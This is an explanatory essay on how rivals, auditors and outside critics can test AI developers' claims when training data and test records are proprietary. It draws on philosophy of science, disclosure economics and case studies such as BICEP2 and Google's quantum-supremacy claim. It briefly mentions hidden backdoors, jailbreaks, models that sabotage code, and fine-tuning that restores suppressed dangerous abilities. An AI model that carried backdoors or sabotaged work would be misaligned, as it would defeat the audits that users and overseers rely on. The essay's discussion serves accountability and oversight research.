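# Can rivals and external auditors stress-test AI claims when the evidence is proprietary?

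## What does it mean to stress-test an AI claim?

The companies that train large AI models also make most of the public statements about them. When a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a model, it usually publishes test scores, a description of what the model will refuse to do, and an account of how the company built and checked it. Customers, investors and governments act on these statements. Stress-testing a claim means searching for conditions under which it would be false, thoroughly enough that finding none counts as evidence for the claim. In most sciences, people other than the claim's author do much of this work by repeating the measurement or examining the data. AI developers keep nearly all of the data to themselves, which matters more for some claims than for others.

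### Four kinds of claim

The most familiar kind of AI claim is a capability score. A company might say that its model solves 80% of the problems in a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Anyone who has the questions and can use the model can try to repeat the measurement. But the score also depends on the harness (the software, tools and instructions through which the model takes the test). Two honest testers may well get different scores, so failing to reproduce the company's score does not by itself refute the claim.

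A claim of absence is a claim that a model does not do something, such as explain how to culture a pathogen or sabotage the code it writes. Taken literally, it covers every possible input. One transcript of the model doing the thing refutes the claim, provided others can rerun the exchange, and the person who found it needs no inside knowledge. But no number of transcripts in which the behavior is absent can prove the claim. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that if testers cannot see how a system works, a finite number of queries guarantees nothing about it without further assumptions.

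Testing a random sample of conversations can help estimate an upper limit on how often a model fails in ordinary use. If a tester draws 10,000 such conversations and finds no failures, the true failure rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000, because at any higher rate a sample of that size would contain no failures less than 5% of the time. A product with ten million conversations a day could still fail about 3,000 times daily. The estimate also holds only for ordinary use, and people who want a model to misbehave do not pick their inputs at random. A backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, could go undetected through any realistic number of random trials. Casper and colleagues list backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) among the failures that tests from the outside tend to miss.

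A single bad transcript can refute the claim that a model never does something, so a careful developer will claim only that the model rarely does it, or doesn't do it in normal use. This hedge is honest, but it makes the claim harder to refute. Critics now have to show how often the behavior occurs, which takes either a great many queries or the company's own logs.

Other claims are about process, such as "we did not train on the test". A model trained on the test questions can score well by recall, so a benchmark result depends on this claim even when nobody states it. Querying the model can raise suspicion, for example if it completes a test question word for word, but the proof is in the training data. A company may also claim that it tested the final version of a model and not an earlier checkpoint (a version saved during training). An auditor might be able to settle that from the company's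 records, but not from the model's answers.

Finally, a company may make a claim about how its product affects people, such as that programmers who use its assistant finish more work, or that the product does not make lonely people lonelier. Outsiders can in principle test such claims by running their own trials, for example by recruiting programmers and giving half of them the tool. Some effects are too rare or too slow to detect in a trial that outsiders could afford. The best evidence for those is often the record of who used the product and how, which the company also holds.

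### What makes a test severe

Passing a test supports a claim only if the claim had a realistic chance of failing. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, has built an account of evidence on this idea, which draws on Karl Popper's view that science advances by exposing its theories to tests they might fail. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) restates her weaker principle, which is that data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it when the method had practically no chance of finding the claim's flaws. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) also gives the fuller version, which is that data support a claim to the extent that it has passed a severe test, meaning one that a false claim would probably have failed.

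A pass is stronger evidence when the test is more severe. Suppose half of 200 claims are true, and a true claim passes the test 95% of the time. If the test catches 80% of false claims, 95 true claims and 20 false ones pass, so a claim that passes has a 95/115, or about 83%, chance of being true. If it catches only 20% of false claims, 95 true claims and 80 false ones pass, and the chance is 95/175, or about 54%, barely above the initial 50%. A press release announcing the pass could be identical in both cases.

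| | Test catches 80% of false claims | Test catches 20% of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| True claims that pass (of 100) | 95 | 95 |
| False claims that pass (of 100) | 20 | 80 |
| Chance that a claim is true after a pass | about 83% | about 54% |
| Chance that a claim is true after a failure | about 6% | 20% |

As the bottom row shows, failing even the weak test is considerable evidence against a claim. An outsider with crude tools can therefore undermine a false claim but can do very little to confirm a true one. It would take about nine independent passes of the weak test to equal one pass of the strong one, and repeated runs of the same test are seldom independent because they share its blind spots.

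This calculation is Bayesian, meaning that it updates a prior belief. Mayo instead measures severity by how often a whole test procedure, including its unreported parts, would go wrong over a hypothetical series of repetitions, as *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) explains. The two approaches agree about why unreported parts matter. Suppose a developer runs the strong test five times with small changes of set-up and publishes only the best run. If the runs are independent, a false claim now passes at least once about 67% of the time, and a true one almost always does. A reader who knew about the other four runs would put the probability that the claim is true at roughly 60%, not 83%, but a reader who sees only the published run cannot make that correction.

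*The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* raises the harder problem for Mayo's account that nobody has a general recipe for how the data would look if the claim were false. A claim can be false in many ways. "It does not sabotage code" is false of a model that sabotages one program in fifty and of a model that sabotages one in a million, but a test with an excellent chance of exposing the first may have almost no chance of exposing the second. So anyone who says "the test catches 80% of false claims" always needs to add how large a flaw they mean, and of what kind. With AI systems, the people best placed to specify this are usually those who built the model and designed the test.

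### Who tests, and with what access

Four parties can test an AI claim. The developer makes the claim and has normally tested it already. A rival is a competing developer, which gains or loses when others believe the claim. An external auditor, which companies also call an "evaluator" or "assessor", is an outside body to which the developer gives some non-public access. An outside critic is anyone else, such as an academic, journalist or customer, who works from public information and the public product.

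| Party | Normally sees | Normally does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | All of its own models, data, test records and staff | Its rivals' equivalents |
| Rival | The public product and papers, plus its own experience of building similar models | The other company's internals, data and records |
| External auditor | The model's answers, sometimes before release; for a few auditors, some internal documents | The full training data and test records |
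| Outside critic | The public product and whatever the company publishes | Anything else |

In practice, the last two rows differ less than the word "auditor" suggests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of ordinary users. A few got early or deeper access, typically under confidential contracts that left the developer with substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. Rivals can also gain know-how by hiring one another's researchers, a channel the table leaves out. Casper and colleagues point out that developers regularly try to make such hires.

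Casper and colleagues also supply the standard terms for what a tester can access. Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs. White-box access includes the model's internals, namely its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while working on an input). It also includes the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further. Grey-box access covers the many arrangements in between. "Outside-the-box" access covers records of how the model was made, such as training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. Brundage and colleagues add staff interviews and records of who decided what. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for weeks or months, would want most of this.

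An example from Casper and colleagues shows how access to a model's internals can strengthen a test. The claim being tested is that a model does not adjust its answers to suit the user's politics. A black-box tester can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the replies, but a clean result covers only the prompts the tester thought of. A tester with access to the internals can train a simple classifier to detect the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to adjust its answers, and that conclusion applies well beyond any list of prompts. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect, and a classifier can also fail because it is a poor classifier. Fine-tuning is a less precise method, but it can restore dangerous abilities that a developer has trained a model not to show,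 sometimes with only a small number of examples.

Auditors can use records of internal tests to see what those tests left out and test that. If they can search the training data, they can trace a fault to its source or check whether the data contained the test questions.

Not everyone thinks an audit always needs deep access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and credits it with two advantages: the same method works on any model, and the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Google went further in 2021, when it told European legislators that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Black-box access and a good set of questions may be enough to check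 a capability score, but black-box access can yield hints at best about a claim like "we did not train on the test." The results also reflect practice only if the auditor queries the same system that customers use. Brundage and colleagues warn that filters, hidden instructions, connected tools and the routing of requests between models can all change after an audit, or differ between customers, while the model's name stays the same.

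### What developers keep back

Most leading developers treat the weights of their best models as trade secrets, although some companies, including Meta and DeepSeek, have released theirs. Even these companies usually keep their training data secret. Companies also tend to withhold the amount of computation ("compute") used in training and the full test logs, which would show unpublished runs. Many products hide some or all of the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Some models are never released to the public. Brundage and colleagues describe developers as running portfolios that include research models, customer-specific variants and internal tools that may have broader permissions than the public product. An accurate audit of the flagship model can therefore miss the developer's riskiest system.

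Some of this secrecy has a defensible purpose. A detailed account of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon would help that person build it, and thieves have already stolen AI research from at least two leading companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. Other reasons are commercial or legal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, that companies see compute as a competitive advantage, and that disclosing risks could increase their liability.

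The same index is the best available measure of how much information outsiders lack. Published in December 2025 by researchers at Stanford and other universities, it scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose to the public. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. This drop probably overstates the decline in disclosure, since the researchers made the questions stricter and kept only nine of the old ones unchanged. But only seven companies agreed to submit reports about themselves, compared with fourteen the year before, so it is hard to attribute the whole drop to the new questions. The scores cover flagship models as of May 2025, which is a long time ago in this industry, and they don't measure what a company may show an auditor in private.

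AI developers disclose least about what goes into building their models. On 34 questions about data, compute and other ingredients, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three points. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which scores the answers for OpenAI's o3 model, awards a single point in its first 28 items, for naming the company's web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out of it. IBM earned all 34 points, so a commercial developer can disclose this much. But IBM may also have less to lose by doing so, since it has less of a lead to protect and put the total cost of one of its models at $10 million.

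Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, but only two, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts that would let others repeat them. Only IBM did the same for an evaluation of risks. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers had to trust that the models had not been trained on the answers.

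## Why would a rival's criticism make a claim more reliable?

A reader who can't check a company's claim may still have good reason to believe it if someone who wanted to refute it has tried and failed. Philosophers and sociologists of science have long given rivals this role. Economists later modeled this process precisely enough to identify conditions under which it fails, including secrecy.

### Criticism as part of science

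Karl Popper, whose view of science underlies the idea of severe testing, held that experience can refute a theory but never confirm it beyond doubt, according to Oregon State University's *Reflection*. The person who thought of a theory is seldom the one most eager to refute it. In a passage from *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, reproduced in idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016), Popper attributes the objectivity of science to the "friendly-hostile co-operation" of many scientists. He doesn't expect any one of them to be objective. If a scientist is certain of a theory, competitors will treat that certainty as a challenge.

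Popper adds that critics need public experience to settle their disputes. By this he means observations and experiments that anyone who takes the trouble can repeat. When an AI company says "we did not train on the test", outsiders have no such observation or experiment to repeat, so on Popper's account nothing can settle a dispute about that claim.

The sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, asked what keeps scientists honest when they are ambitious and racing to publish first. One of his answers is a norm he calls organised scepticism, under which scientists suspend judgment on a claim until they have examined the evidence and the logic. Another is disinterestedness, which he treats as a product of institutions. He sees no satisfactory evidence that scientists have better characters than other people, but their colleagues can check their results, so they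 seldom gain by cheating. Merton thought this made fraud virtually absent from science, which was probably too generous, and he gave no count to support it. Hillmert, in *The “Normative Structure” of Social Science*, concludes that scholars, mainly in the social sciences, have come to recognise Merton's principles more widely without fully putting them into practice.

Merton's explanation fits AI developers badly in two respects. He calls secrecy the antithesis of the norm that scientists share their findings, and he saw that this norm conflicts with treating technology as private property. He also notes that scientists answer mainly to other experts, whereas doctors and lawyers serve clients who cannot judge the work. He expects experts to abuse their authority more when the lay audience matters most and qualified colleagues lose control. An AI company sells to a lay audience, and experts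 at other companies can't see its data.

The philosopher Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, explains why critics need to differ from the people they criticise. In her view, data support a theory only when combined with background assumptions. Suppose a model refuses all of 1,000 test requests for help with a pathogen, and the company concludes that it would refuse a determined attacker. The company is assuming that the test requests resemble what an attacker would write. The refusals are not evidence for that assumption, and someone with a different background is more likely to notice it than the people who wrote the requests, who may not realise they have made it.

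Longino sets four conditions for criticism that does this job:

- There must be public forums in which people can criticise evidence, methods and assumptions.
- There must be uptake, meaning that the community's beliefs change over time in response to criticism. Tolerating dissenters is not enough.
- There must be publicly recognised standards, so that a critic can show why an objection matters to what the community is trying to do.
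- There must be equality of intellectual authority, so that a consensus comes from argument and not from political or economic power or from shutting out a relevant perspective.

The condition of equality counts against an arrangement in which the company that makes a claim also picks who may examine it and can end their access. Longino says the condition does not give everyone the same authority on every matter regardless of their training or record.

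Even an open-minded AI company seems to need outside critics. An internal team that sincerely tries to break its own model still shares an employer with the model's builders, and probably many of their assumptions. Eigi (2015), in *On the social nature of objectivity*, argues that even completely open individuals can get the criticism that objectivity requires only in a community. Eigi was replying to the philosopher Justin Biddle, who objected that if Longino's ideal scientists are open to any criticism, they could presumably criticise their own beliefs and would not need a community.

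### Why silence can count against a seller

The points above assume that critics already have the evidence. Whether a company will hand it over is a separate question, and the first economists to model it were surprisingly optimistic. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that under certain conditions a seller will reveal everything, even if it has no competitor and no law requires it to.

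His example is a seller of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box, cannot lie about it, and may say as much or as little as he likes. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst consistent with what he has said, the seller does best to state the true number.

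The same thing happens when many sellers differ in quality, through a process economists call unravelling. If all the sellers stay silent, buyers pay each of them a price based on average quality. Sellers who are better than average then gain by disclosing their quality. This lowers the average among those still silent, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst.

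Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The data are verifiable, so he can withhold them but cannot misreport them. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Both economists make clear that the assumptions are strong. Buyers must know that the seller knows the truth, and they must draw the right conclusion from what the seller leaves out. Communication and checking must cost almost nothing. The statement must also be specific enough to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague. The claim "our safest model yet" is closer to the doctor's. Milgrom adds that buyers must be able to detect when the seller is withholding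 information, which amounts to verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know".

If these assumptions held for AI, customers would infer the worst about any company that keeps its training data secret. They do not seem to do this, and it isn't obvious that they should.

One reason is that a silent company may have nothing to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result can then stay silent and be mistaken for one with an inconclusive result. Suppose that half of all products are good and that 20% of tests are inconclusive. Sellers with proof of a good product show it, and everyone else is silent. Of 100 sellers, 40 are silent because they know their product is bad and 20 because their tests were inconclusive. Ten of those 20 have a good product. Buyers should therefore give a silent seller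 a 10/60 chance, or about 17%, of having a good product, whereas Grossman's buyers would give it no chance. If half of the tests are inconclusive, the chance rises to a third. An AI company that publishes no result for a dangerous capability may have found it, gotten an inconclusive result, or never tested for it. To interpret the company's silence, outsiders need to know which tests it ran.

Readers also have limited time. Milgrom shows that when a salesman has many results and the buyer can take in only a few, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a company has 20 results that are pure noise, spread evenly between 0 and 100. The best three will average about 90. As with a developer that publishes only the best of five runs, readers can correct for this only if they know how many results there were. A critic can therefore help just by establishing how many tests the company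 ran.

### When disclosure gives away a secret

Developers most often explain their silence by saying that disclosure would help their competitors. A small change to Grossman's example shows how much difference this makes.

Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only the firm itself knows its quality. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. A firm can prove its quality, but doing so reveals a secret to rivals, which costs the firm c. A firm of quality q that discloses therefore earns q − c.

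Suppose that every firm below some quality level t stays silent. The average quality of the silent firms is then t/2, and buyers pay them that. A firm at t must do equally well whether it discloses or stays silent, so t − c = t/2, where c is the cost of disclosure. This gives t = 2c, so only firms with a quality above twice the cost of disclosure will disclose.

| Cost of disclosure (c) | Firms that disclose | Share of firms that stay silent | Price of a silent firm's product |
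|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 0% | – |
| 10 | Those above 20 | 20% | 10 |
| 25 | Those above 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 40 | Those above 80 | 80% | 40 |
| 50 or more | None | 100% | 50 |

The unravelling still starts, but it stops early. With c = 10, if every firm were silent, the price would be 50 and firms above 60 would gain by disclosing. Their disclosure would lower the price of the remaining silent firms to 30, so firms above 40 would disclose too, then those above 30, then those above 25. The process stops at 20, because firms below that would pay more to disclose than they would gain.

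If proving quality costs c = 40, a firm of quality 79 and a firm of quality 2 both stay silent, and both sell at 40. The better firm stays silent because proving its quality would net it only 39, not because it is hiding anything bad. Buyers would be wrong to treat its silence as proof of a terrible product, and the firm of quality 2 benefits because they can't tell the two apart. AI companies say they are in roughly this position, and the example shows that the excuse can be true for some firms while it shelters others.

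Firms as a group would also prefer that nobody disclosed. Buyers pay 50 on average whether or not firms disclose, so disclosure only moves money from worse firms to better ones, and the firms that disclose bear the cost. At c = 10, that cost averages 8 per firm across the industry. An industry might therefore settle on a custom of disclosing little, although any strong firm would gain by breaking it as long as c is below 50.

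The example makes the crude assumption that every firm loses the same amount by disclosing. A company with a real technical lead probably has more to lose than a laggard, so some of the best firms may stay silent too.

But in this example, if an outside auditor could confirm a firm's quality without revealing its secret, and so cut the cost of disclosure from 40 to 10, the share of silent firms would fall from 80% to 20%. A fine of 30 for staying silent would have the same effect on the disclosure threshold as that cut.

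Grossman describes another way around the problem when quality is too hard to communicate or verify but failure is easy to see. A car buyer can't judge how well the maker built the car, but can tell when it breaks down. A seller can offer a full warranty against breakdowns, and buyers will suspect any seller who offers less. An AI company could likewise promise to pay for certain failures without revealing how it built the model. This would work only for failures that customers notice and can trace to the model, and only up to the amount the company can pay.

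### What an opponent adds

In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, buyers' scepticism is enough to make sellers disclose what they know, so no rival is needed. Rivals become important when the audience is less sophisticated. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies a decision-maker who depends on information from parties with something to gain. If the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences, competition between the parties may be unnecessary. Otherwise, competition is not generally enough, but even a naive decision-maker can reach the truth if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed and their evidence is verifiable.

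If a box holds 40 apples and the seller says "at least 40", a naive buyer takes this at face value and guesses 70, the midpoint between 40 and 100. A rival who wants the guess to be low, and who can also prove what is in the box, adds "at most 40". The buyer now knows the number without having thought about anyone's motives. The rival has a true fact that would lower any guess that is too high, just as the seller has one that would raise any guess that is too low.

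Finding evidence also takes effort. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) considered how to motivate people to look for it when the client can reward them only according to the resulting decision. Suppose one investigator must look for reasons both for and against a change, and earns a bonus if the client decides to act. Once the investigator finds a good reason on one side, they have no incentive to search the other. A good reason there would cancel the first, and the client would do nothing, just as if the investigator had never searched. Two advocates avoid this conflict because each searches one side and is rewarded when that side prevails. Courts with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer work somewhat like this.

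*Partisan Advocates*, an article in the Bulletin of Economic Research that extends this work, finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially as advocates. That makes sense if a partisan already wants one of the outcomes. A competing AI company is an extreme case because it wants its rival's claims to fail even if nobody pays it.

Adding a critic can nevertheless leave the audience worse off. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that this can happen when verifiable evidence is costly to disclose, because one party's disclosure tends to replace another's.

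The costly-disclosure example can reproduce this. Take c = 10, and suppose that a rival's tests will reveal the firm's quality half of the time without exposing its secret. The firm now has less reason to disclose, because the rival may reveal its quality anyway. The threshold doubles from 20 to 40. A firm of quality 40 gets 30 if it discloses, and if it stays silent it gets 40 or 20 with equal chances, which also averages 30. So 40% of firms stay silent, and the rival reveals the quality of half of them. Buyers still don't know the quality of 20% of firms, the same share as before, but those firms now range from 0 to 40 instead of from 0 to 20. The buyers' guesses can therefore be wrong by up to 20 points instead of 10.

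Rivals can still be useful, but the number of critics is a poor measure of scrutiny if each new critic gives the company a reason to publish less.

### What fails when an assumption goes

A rival's criticism seems likely to make a claim more reliable when the rival is competent, can see the evidence, gains from being right, is free to publish, and is owed a reply. Critics of AI claims often lack at least one of these advantages.

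A rival who cannot see the evidence cannot prove "at most 40", so the naive buyer goes back to guessing 70. The rival can still gather indirect evidence by testing the public product. It can also point out what the seller left out, which makes the buyer less naive. But the seller can reply that the missing facts are trade secrets, and that reply is sometimes fair, as in the case of the firm of quality 79.

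Poor access to evidence also gives rivals less reason to check a claim. Suppose a check costs a rival $10 and exposing a false claim earns it $100. If the test catches 80% of false claims, the check is worth running when the rival thinks the claim has more than a 12.5% chance of being false. If the test catches only 20%, that chance must be above 50%. Outsiders who can run only weak tests will therefore skip many claims that an insider would think worth checking.

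A rival gains when people stop believing a competitor's claim, even if the claim is true, so it has a reason to be accurate only if a false accusation would hurt it, for example by damaging its reputation. The parties' interests must also be opposed. Two AI companies compete over whose model writes better code, but they are much less opposed over whether models of this kind are safe to sell, because a rival that exposes a weakness common to the whole industry damages its own product as well. Rivals are therefore likely to attack claims of superiority eagerly and leave shared claims about safety mostly alone. An auditor who depends on the developer for future work also has a weak incentive to find faults, since finding one may mean losing a customer.

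An incompetent critic who runs a model with poor tools or instructions may report that a true claim has failed, and one who writes weak tests will pass a false claim. If there are enough false alarms, people stop listening to the real ones. Rivals are unusually competent critics because they have built similar systems and know where such systems tend to break. Developers are therefore often most reluctant to show their private records to the people best able to interpret them.

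If critics can find faults but not report them, the public record can be badly misleading even if everyone involved tells the truth. Suppose that auditors examine 100 models and find a serious fault in 50. The developers hold a publication veto, a contractual right to block a report, and use it to block 40 of the 50 bad reports. The public sees 60 reports, of which 50, or 83%, are clean.

The damage depends on whether readers know the audits took place. If each developer had to announce an audit when it began, readers would notice the 40 missing reports and could draw the same conclusion as Grossman's buyers. It is harder for readers to correct for a right to remove passages, unless the report shows where passages were removed and roughly what kind of material they contained.

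Finally, a company may carry on as before even after a critic has seen, understood and published everything. Longino's condition of uptake rules this out. In Grossman's market the buyers enforce it by paying less to a seller who doesn't answer. If an AI company's customers don't understand the objection or don't care about it, someone else has to apply the pressure, such as a regulator, an insurer or a court. Answering can also require revealing the secret that the company wants to protect. It then helps if someone can hear the answer in confidence and tell the public whether it was good, though the public must then trust that person instead of the company.

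### Critics who manufacture doubt

A motivated critic may profit just by making people doubt a claim, even without refuting it, as tobacco companies found when research began to link smoking with cancer. Merton saw that interested parties can borrow the authority of science for their own ends because laypeople often cannot tell it from an imitation. Answering an objection properly can take months, even if raising it took little effort. A rival AI developer could also demand proof mainly to learn how its competitor's system works.

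Rivals have a motive to attack a claim even when it is true. This is a serious objection to relying on them, and trusting them to be fair doesn't answer it. A partial answer is to consider how much more often a rival attacks false claims than true ones. If it attacks 90% of false claims and 85% of true ones, an attack should raise a reader's suspicion that a claim is false from 50% to only about 51%. The attack is almost worthless as evidence because the rival would probably have made it anyway. If the rival instead supplies a transcript that anyone can reproduce, its motive hardly matters, because readers no longer have to take its word.

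Similarly, Longino's public standards require a community to consider relevant criticism, but only objections that affect its goals. The community doesn't yet owe a reply to a critic who can't say which step of the argument is wrong, or what result would settle the matter, and it doesn't owe another reply to a critic who repeats an objection after receiving a good answer.

Requiring critics to provide evidence works less well when the evidence is secret. An honest outside critic may suspect that a model was trained on its test questions but have no way to show it. If the company only had to answer objections backed by evidence, it could dismiss this critic along with the cynical ones, and it would benefit from its secrecy. A fairer standard would ask critics for the best evidence available to someone in their position, and would require more from the company the more evidence it controls.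 The company also shouldn't be the sole judge of which objections are relevant, or it could use the standard to exclude people.

### The conditions for useful criticism

No single party has to meet every condition. A rival may bring the motive and the skill, and an auditor may bring the access. But the parts have to connect: what an auditor sees and may not repeat is of no use to the rival who would have understood it. Criticism makes an AI claim more reliable to the extent that:

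1. The critic can see the evidence on which the claim depends, including how many tests the developer ran and which ones it left out.
2. The critic gains from being right and loses from being wrong, and does not share the developer's interest in having the claim believed.
3. The critic has the skill and resources to run a test that a false claim would probably fail.
4. The critic may publish the result, or the public at least learns that an examination took place and that something is missing from the report.
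5. The developer must answer, because someone with power over it will act if it doesn't.
6. Critics and developers accept public standards for what counts as a fault and as an adequate answer, and the developer does not control those standards.

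## How have rivals fared in other sciences, with and without the evidence?

Astronomers, computer scientists and drug companies have all tested the claims of direct competitors. The critics mostly had the skill and motive to find faults. The disputes differed in whether critics could access the evidence and publish what they found, and in who designed the test.

### BICEP2 and the missing dust map

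In March 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a small telescope at the South Pole, announced that it had found traces of gravitational waves from the first moments of the universe. Many cosmologists think the universe began with inflation, a brief burst of extremely rapid expansion. Inflation should have produced gravitational waves, which would have left a faint swirling pattern, called B-modes, in the polarisation of the cosmic microwave background (the oldest light that telescopes can observe). Cosmologists express the strength of these waves relative to ordinary ripples in density as a ratio, r, which is zero if there are no such waves. Ade, Aikin and colleagues (2014), in *Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2*, reported r = 0.20, with an uncertainty of +0.07 and −0.05, and put the evidence against r = 0 at seven standard deviations.

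That figure rested on the assumption that the pattern came from the early universe. Dust grains in our own galaxy line up with its magnetic field and emit polarised light, which can produce B-modes too. Dust shines much more brightly at higher frequencies, so astronomers can distinguish it from the cosmic background by observing at several frequencies. BICEP2 observed at only one, 150 GHz. The team running the European satellite Planck had the best measurements of polarised dust, at 353 GHz. That team was also searching for B-modes and had not yet released its full results.

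The BICEP2 team worked around the gap with six models of the dust. Two of them used slides that Planck researchers had shown at a conference in April 2013. According to Science News' *Dustup emerges over gravitational waves discovery*, the team extracted numbers from a preliminary map on one of these slides, which showed what fraction of the light was polarised. When the team subtracted the dust model it weighted most heavily, r fell only from 0.20 to 0.16. The team concluded that dust was highly unlikely to account for most of the signal.

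But the team seems to have misread the slide. *BICEP2 News*, a blog post from that May, relays the physicist Adam Falkowski's complaint that the team had overlooked a label on it, "Not CIB subtracted". The CIB, or cosmic infrared background, is the combined glow of distant galaxies. Dividing the polarised light by a total that includes this glow makes the dust look less polarised than it is. The mistake matters a lot because the predicted dust signal depends on the square of the polarised fraction. The team's models assumed a fraction of about 5% and predicted a dust signal 5 to 10 times too weak to explain what BICEP2 saw. A true fraction of 11% to 16% would have closed that gap.

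Flauger, Hill and Spergel (2014) write in *Toward an Understanding of Foreground Emission in the BICEP2 Region* that the map on the slide was never meant for quantitative analysis, and they consider fractions from 8% to 17%. They also found that the four models not built from the slides assumed roughly the same fraction, 5%, so all six models had the same weakness.

These three critics were outside both teams' inner circles, but they could redo most of the BICEP2 team's analysis because it had put its processed measurements online. They found that a model with gravitational waves and no dust fitted the 150 GHz data about as well as a model with dust and no gravitational waves. This showed that the claim was unproven, but they couldn't show that it was false, because their estimates of the dust were uncertain by a factor of about three and the low end still left room for gravitational waves.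 They said Planck's data and new observations at 100 GHz would be crucial.

Clement Pryke, one of the BICEP2 team's leaders, told *Science* that the team stood by its paper but that it was unclear what the Planck plot showed. In the version published in a journal in June, the team conceded in the abstract that dust might be bright enough to explain the entire signal, but still reported r = 0.20.

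In September the Planck team published its own dust measurements. They showed so much dust that Physics World ran the headline *BICEP2 gravitational wave result bites the dust thanks to new Planck data*, but they were noisy in the patch of sky BICEP2 had mapped. The two teams then pooled their data. The map of this patch from BICEP2 and its successor, the Keck Array, had about a twentieth of the noise of Planck's map at a similar frequency, and Planck had data at other frequencies.

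*A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (Ade, Aghanim and colleagues, 2015) describes how the two teams tested for dust. Dust should have the same pattern in both teams' maps but be about 25 times brighter in Planck's 353 GHz map than in BICEP2/Keck's 150 GHz map. The teams correlated the maps, which in effect means multiplying them together and averaging. Noise in one instrument is unrelated to noise in the other, so it tends to cancel, leaving whatever both maps contain. A pattern remained, and it was much brighter at 353 GHz, as expected of dust. The teams detected dust at 5.1 standard deviations.

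| Analysis | What it assumed about dust | Value of r |
|---|---|---|
| BICEP2, first result | None | 0.20 (+0.07, −0.05) |
| BICEP2, after subtracting its preferred model | Estimate from a Planck conference slide | 0.16 (+0.06, −0.05) |
| Joint analysis with Planck | Measured with Planck's maps | 0.048 (+0.035, −0.032) |

The last value is compatible with zero. If there were no gravitational waves, a result at least that high would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. The joint analysis does not rule out gravitational waves either, since its upper limit on r is 0.12 at 95% confidence. It also found nothing wrong with the telescope, and further data from the Keck Array had confirmed the excess signal. The BICEP2 team had measured the signal correctly but misinterpreted it, which is the kind of error that someone with different data is well placed to catch.

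The correction was quick, taking less than a year. It probably helped that neither team could settle the matter alone, so each had something to gain from sharing, and that the Planck team intended to publish its maps eventually. Social ties between the teams were no substitute for the data. *Cosmic backgrounds of relic gravitons and their absolute normalization* (2014) notes that some researchers belonged to both collaborations, but the first analysis still relied on a slide.

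### Google's 10,000 years

IBM found it much easier to test a claim that Google made in October 2019. Google's Sycamore processor is a quantum computer with 53 working qubits, the quantum counterparts of ordinary bits. *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor* (Arute, Arya and colleagues, 2019) reported that Sycamore had taken 200 seconds to complete a task that would take the best supercomputer about 10,000 years. The task was to run a random sequence of quantum operations and sample the results. It had little practical use, but Google described it publicly and in full, so anyone could look for a faster way to do it on an ordinary computer.

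Google claimed that its chip had performed the task and that no ordinary computer could do so in a reasonable time. Critics could refute the second claim by finding a single good algorithm for ordinary computers, without seeing inside Google's chip.

IBM, a direct rival that builds its own quantum computers, had also built Summit, the supercomputer in Google's comparison. Its researchers replied within days that Summit could do the same task in 2.5 days. To simulate 53 qubits exactly, a computer must track 2⁵³ numbers, or about 9 quadrillion. At eight bytes each, these take up about 72 petabytes, far more than Summit's working memory could hold. Google had therefore assumed a method that needs less memory but much more time. IBM's paper, *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits* (2019), proposes storing the numbers on Summit's disks as well as in its memory.

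IBM's estimate was nearly 1.5 million times shorter than Google's, but it still implied that the quantum chip was about 1,000 times faster than Summit. IBM did not run the full simulation, so a sceptical reader in 2019 had only the two companies' calculations to compare.

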